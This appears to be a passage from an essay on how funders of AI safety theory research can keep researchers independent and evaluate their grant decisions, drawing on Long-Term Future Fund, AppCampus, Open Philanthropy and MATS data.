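A researcher with two funders can disagree with one and keep working. She is also less likely to lose all her funding at once. If she has one funder, with a 10% chance of stopping its support in a given year, she has a 10% chance of losing everything that year. With two such funders, each paying half her salary and deciding independently, that chance falls to 1%, but she also has an 18% chance of losing half.

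There is some historical support for this safeguard. Galileo and his contemporaries often looked for several patrons because no single one paid enough. David uses economic theory to argue that competition between patrons gave scholars better terms and more autonomy. But those patrons were rivals, since a famous astronomer brought more prestige to his own patron than to others. If the mathematician finds a good definition of a goal, every funder who cares about AI safety benefits, whoever paid for the work. In that case, economic theory predicts worse terms for the researcher, and funders may wait for each other to pay.

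To be independent, funders therefore need separate money and, as far as possible, separate advisers. Five regrantors who spend one donor's money protect a grantee from the opinions of any one regrantor, but not from the donor's bankruptcy. Independence takes more work, because several organisations have to assess the same researcher and she has to satisfy all of them. Funders could save her some of that work by sharing an application form, as long as they don't see each other's decisions before making their own.

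An exit grant, such as six months' pay when support ends, also makes it safer for researchers to displease a funder. It should be automatic, since a payment that depends on leaving on good terms would give them another reason to keep quiet. The funder can still refuse it in cases of fraud.

For four people on $100,000 a year, the funder must set aside $200,000, which could have paid for another two years of research. If someone leaves for another job without needing their share of the reserve, the funder gets that share back. A separate charity should hold the reserve, because money in the funder's own account may be lost in a collapse like FTX's. Even a separate charity might not protect the money if the original donor obtained it dishonestly.

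### When employees of AI companies choose

Manifund's plan to have laboratory employees fund part of their own regranting budgets creates a conflict of interest. Many of these employees own shares in their employer, may want to hire the people they fund, and have colleagues whom the research might embarrass.

The conflict is clearest when a grantee wants to test whether the company's products are safe, but it can also affect theory. Suppose the mathematician's definition implies that the company's newest system has a goal its developers did not intend. An employee who pays her salary would have to welcome a result that could delay a release and reduce the value of his shares. He might also sincerely disagree with her, since people usually join a company because they find its approach reasonable. Neither of them could be sure how much his interests had affected his judgement.

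Excluding such people would deprive the field of a lot of money and expertise. A better rule would require all regrantors to publicly name their employer and state whether they have a financial interest in it. When research could help or harm that employer, someone without such an interest should also have to approve the grant. A second approval would make regranting slower, which removes some of its appeal, and a cautious approver may block the grants that an enthusiast would have made.

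The grant agreement should also let the researcher publish without showing her results to the company first. If the support lasts more than a year, no more than about half of her income should come from employees of any one company. Otherwise, four regrantors from the same company could each make a modest grant and together provide all her income.

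## Checking afterwards whether the choices were good

If a funder starts paying the mathematician at the end of 2026, it won't know much about the result before 2030. By then the staff who chose her may have left. The person who knows her work best will probably be the one who argued for the grant, and he will want to believe he was right.

The people who make a choice often judge it afterwards. Open Philanthropy's staff write predictions about the grants they recommend, and Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that the person who wrote a prediction usually scores it too. This is practical, because that person is the grantee's main contact. At MATS, mentors choose the fellows and later rate them. Even Shimi, who was unusually critical of Refine, was assessing his own programme.

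Rejected candidates get much less attention. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) examines 17 programmes in a field that has received at least $70 million, and finds that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. The programmes that discussed what participants would have done without the programme had only asked the participants themselves.

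Some funders' mistakes are famous. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* says that Patrick Brown's 1992 proposal for genetic microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, got the worst score he had ever seen. Ed Boyden, who thought of enlarging specimens so that microscopes could show more detail, had nine of his first ten grant applications rejected. But both men became well known because they did the work anyway. Researchers who gave up after a bad score or rejection left no such stories, so nobody can tell from these cases how often funders make this mistake.

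### Sempere's review of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere tried to assess, from outside the fund, how its grants of November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He aimed for a quick assessment rather than a thorough one, searching Google and two online forums for each person's work and contacting few people. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

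| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, which is 48% of the grants and about 40% of the money. Sempere calls this "a 30 to 40% success rate". The 40% roughly matches the share of the money, or the 11 grants as a share of all 28, but nothing in the table gives 30%. He was disappointed at first, then thought the rate might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

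The six grants with little information matter more than this discrepancy. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere first took the lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He would have trouble distinguishing a theorist who had recorded failed definitions in a private notebook from one who had done nothing.

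Sempere's categories also depend on what the fund expected. If a manager thought a project had a 10% chance of working, its failure was the expected result, but a reviewer would be unlikely to call it "as successful as expected". The fund had published long explanations, but Sempere found the reasoning for some grants unclear, so he often had to guess what success would have meant.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. Sempere suggests a model in which people work on something for free, show they can do it and then get paid, though he notes drawbacks. One is that it favours people with savings. The better results of experienced grantees may also be partly an illusion, because someone with an established audience leaves more for a reviewer to find.

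The two assessments he published illustrate this, and neither grant was for theory. One paid Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. The other supported a community centre in Moscow, which kept going and later covered its own costs. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the April 2019 round also included Ought, a non-profit that tries to apply alignment ideas in practice. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the fund's theorists did.

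Sempere kept the other verdicts private. He thought most grantees had taken risky bets in good faith, and that a bad public review could make them feel worse and lead others to treat them badly. He also knew that his judgements were speculative and that a mistake could badly harm a grantee. These worries were realistic, since readers had already publicly attacked some of the April 2019 grants. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful, but outsiders cannot check his ratings. A funder could avoid some of these problems by telling grantees at the start that it will commission a review, and by publishing it only with their consent and alongside their reply.

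### The apps that an accelerator turned down

Sempere looked only at people who got money. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* follows the rejected applicants as well. It covers AppCampus, a Finnish accelerator (a programme that gives new ventures money and training) that Microsoft, Nokia and Aalto University set up in 2012. AppCampus gave developers €20,000 to €70,000 each to make apps for Windows phones, and changed its way of choosing them twice:

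- At first a board of four people discussed the proposals and voted, mainly looking for novel ideas.
- From April 2013, one member of staff assessed each proposal and the chief executive reviewed the result. Staff looked for mass appeal, and later also for a track record.
- From December 2013, most applicants came through referrals or small camps to which Microsoft's local partners invited them, and a track record counted heavily.

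The researchers had data on 3,580 submissions. In 2018 and 2019, their assistants searched app stores, team websites, social media and archived pages to find out whether each rejected team had released its app anyway. Pairs of assistants coded 242 submissions separately and disagreed on fewer than 6%. The study counts a funded app as a false positive if nobody released it or it got fewer than 10,000 downloads, and a rejected app as a false negative if it reached 500,000 downloads.

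| | Board | One assessor | Preselection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,774 | 1,137 | 669 |
| Funded | 143 | 100 | 184 |
| Funded apps that failed | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Funded apps that reached 500,000 downloads | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Rejected apps that reached 500,000 downloads | 6 (0.4%) | 8 (0.8%) | 12 (2.5%) |

AppCampus chose better than chance. Across all three periods, a funded app was more than eight times as likely as a rejected one to reach 500,000 downloads, although the money and training explain part of that difference. But because AppCampus rejected over 3,100 proposals, even a tiny error rate meant that it turned down 16 of the 32 apps that reached a million downloads.

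The last set of rules attracted better submissions but made AppCampus worse at choosing among them. After adjusting for differences between submissions, funded apps were 3.8 percentage points more likely to succeed than rejected ones under the first two sets of rules, but only 0.4 points more likely under the third. The study offers two explanations. Staff gave too much weight to past successes, some of which had been luck, and experienced developers may have submitted their weaker projects because they could pay for the best ones in other ways. AppCampus rejected 12 successful apps in the last period, five of them mainly because the team had no track record. Under the board, it rejected six successful apps, none for that reason.

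The numbers are small, and AppCampus changed several things at once, so the study can't show that relying on track records caused the errors. The evidence that developers held back their best projects is only suggestive. Still, the result should worry a funder that responds to a disappointing round by demanding more published papers. AppCampus also changed its rules after 11 months and again eight months later, long before anyone had traced the apps it rejected.

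This kind of check would be harder for a funder of theorists, because there is no public count, like downloads, that shows whether a definition is good. Rejection can also hide a mistake by changing what the applicant does next. If a mathematician would have done excellent work with three years' pay, but took a job in insurance when the funder refused her, a later search would make the refusal look correct. Following up rejected applicants therefore finds only those who succeeded without the money, and the funder may have wrongly rejected many more.

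### What to write down when making the grant

A later review is much easier if the funder has recorded what it expected. For the mathematician, each evaluator could write a paragraph on why she might succeed and estimate the probability of a few events happening by the end of 2029. For example, a researcher who doesn't know her might use her definition in his own work, or two of three readers chosen now by the funder might think her writing changes how someone should approach the question.

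Evaluators should each record their judgement of a candidate before they discuss her. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the managers made their decisions that year through a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. A fund needs to keep the separate votes, not only the final list, to find out later whether the discussions helped and whose judgement was best.

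Vague conditions for renewing a grant are of little use. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing MIRI's support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It didn't say what would count as a stronger case, and a year later it made a much larger grant, in large part because of one enthusiastic review. Its advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That condition has a date, so by 2036 people should at least know whether it was met.

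Experience with other grants suggests how such forecasts go wrong. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false, according to Prieto. Their average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than if they had always said 50%. Things they were over 90% sure of happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and 487 were overdue for scoring. In *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), the charity evaluator GiveWell reports that it checked 198 of its forecasts and found it was often too optimistic about timelines. It also couldn't score some forecasts on time because they depended on analyses it hadn't finished. A funder should therefore set aside money for the final review when it makes the grant, and have someone other than the forecaster do the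 scoring.

### Following some of the people who were rejected

Following every applicant would cost too much, and a random sample would miss most of the interesting cases. If AppCampus had followed 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants, there would have been more than a 40% chance that none of them had succeeded.

Suppose a funder rejects 190 people in a year. It could follow the ten who came closest to getting a grant, up to ten others whom at least one evaluator strongly supported, and ten chosen at random from the rest. Three years later, someone would spend half an hour looking for each person's work and send a short email asking what they did and who paid for it. This would take about 15 hours for 30 people, plus time for the replies. The random sample is meant to catch people nobody noticed, and each person in it represents about 17 rejected applicants. The application form should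 ask for permission to follow up.

A funder should follow the people in the sample even if they never apply again. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a comparison of researchers who narrowly missed a grant with others who narrowly won one. Those who missed out and later reapplied went on to have a higher citation impact, but there was little robust evidence across funders that rejection makes people stronger. This is probably because people whose work is going well are more willing to try again. A funder that heard only from people who reapplied would underestimate the harm its rejections did.

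Buck and Marcum (2025) would go further and publish at least the abstracts and review scores of unfunded applications, so that other researchers can judge the funder. They also think funders might then support a wider range of projects. Their argument relies on applicants asking for taxpayers' money, so it is weaker for a private fund. Publication could also hurt a newcomer if a future employer found her rejection online. Sharing the records privately with an outside reviewer would keep much of the benefit.

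### Asking rival schools to read the work

The funder then needs judges for work that has no agreed standard. It could ask three theorists, including at least one from a school that disagrees with the grantee, to read a set of papers and notes with the names removed. The set should also include work by rejected applicants and a few pieces by established researchers for comparison. For each piece, the readers would name the best idea, point out any serious errors, and say whether the piece would change what they work on.

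Readers will often disagree. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to compare the value of 15 very different research documents, a task that took each of them an hour or two. Their answers varied a lot from person to person, and one person's answers also varied when he posed similar comparisons differently. A funder can test a reader's consistency by giving them the same piece twice, some weeks apart. If the two answers differ a lot, the funder should give them little weight.

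Disagreement between schools is still informative. If a rival thinks the mathematician asked the wrong question but can't fault her reasoning, and says she made him change his own argument, that is better evidence than praise from her friends. She should also be able to reply to reviews. After Open Philanthropy's twelve reviewers assessed MIRI's papers, Soares (2016) answered them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He attached views on MIRI's research method that Yudkowsky had written down before the reviews, so readers could see that MIRI hadn't invented its defence afterwards.

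### Scoring each signal separately

A funder that records only its final decision can't tell whether good choices came from the referrers, the test or the interview. It should keep the original scores and compare each one separately with the later judgements.

MATS (2026) made a similar check on its fellows. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted whom MATS admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Of all the types of reference, those from AI safety organisations were most strongly linked with selection. They were only modestly linked with the ratings, and other information in the application explained most of that link. All the information in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

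The coding test may still have been good at ruling out the weakest applicants, since mentors rated only the people who were admitted. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. The analysis still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. MATS would not have noticed the problem if it had kept only an overall score.

### How little twenty grants can show

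Suppose a funder makes four three-year grants a year and gives every candidate a work test. After five years of grants and three years of waiting, it has 20 results. Readers think nine of the 20 people did valuable work. Prieto's method for putting a range around a small number of results, which assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand, gives these figures:

| Grantees | Did valuable work | 90% range for the true rate |
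|---|---|---|
| All | 9 of 20 | 29% to 63% |
| Higher test scores | 6 of 10 | 35% to 80% |
| Lower test scores | 3 of 10 | 14% to 56% |

High scorers succeeded twice as often, but if the test were worthless, luck alone would favour them by at least this much about 18% of the time. Even if the true rates are 60% and 30%, the funder would need about 42 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, which would take 21 years of grants.

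Unreliable judges make this worse. If they mistake good work for bad, or bad for good, one time in five, the difference they see shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. The funder then needs about 120 people in each group, or 60 years of grants.

A small funder therefore shouldn't rewrite its rules because of one good or bad cohort. It can still learn from individual cases, for example by finding that it rejected three strong people because the same evaluator couldn't follow their proposals. To learn which signals predict success, it has to combine its records with those of other funders. Ten funders of this size could pool records of 240 grants after six years, but the records would be comparable only if the funders used similar tests and asked their readers the same questions.
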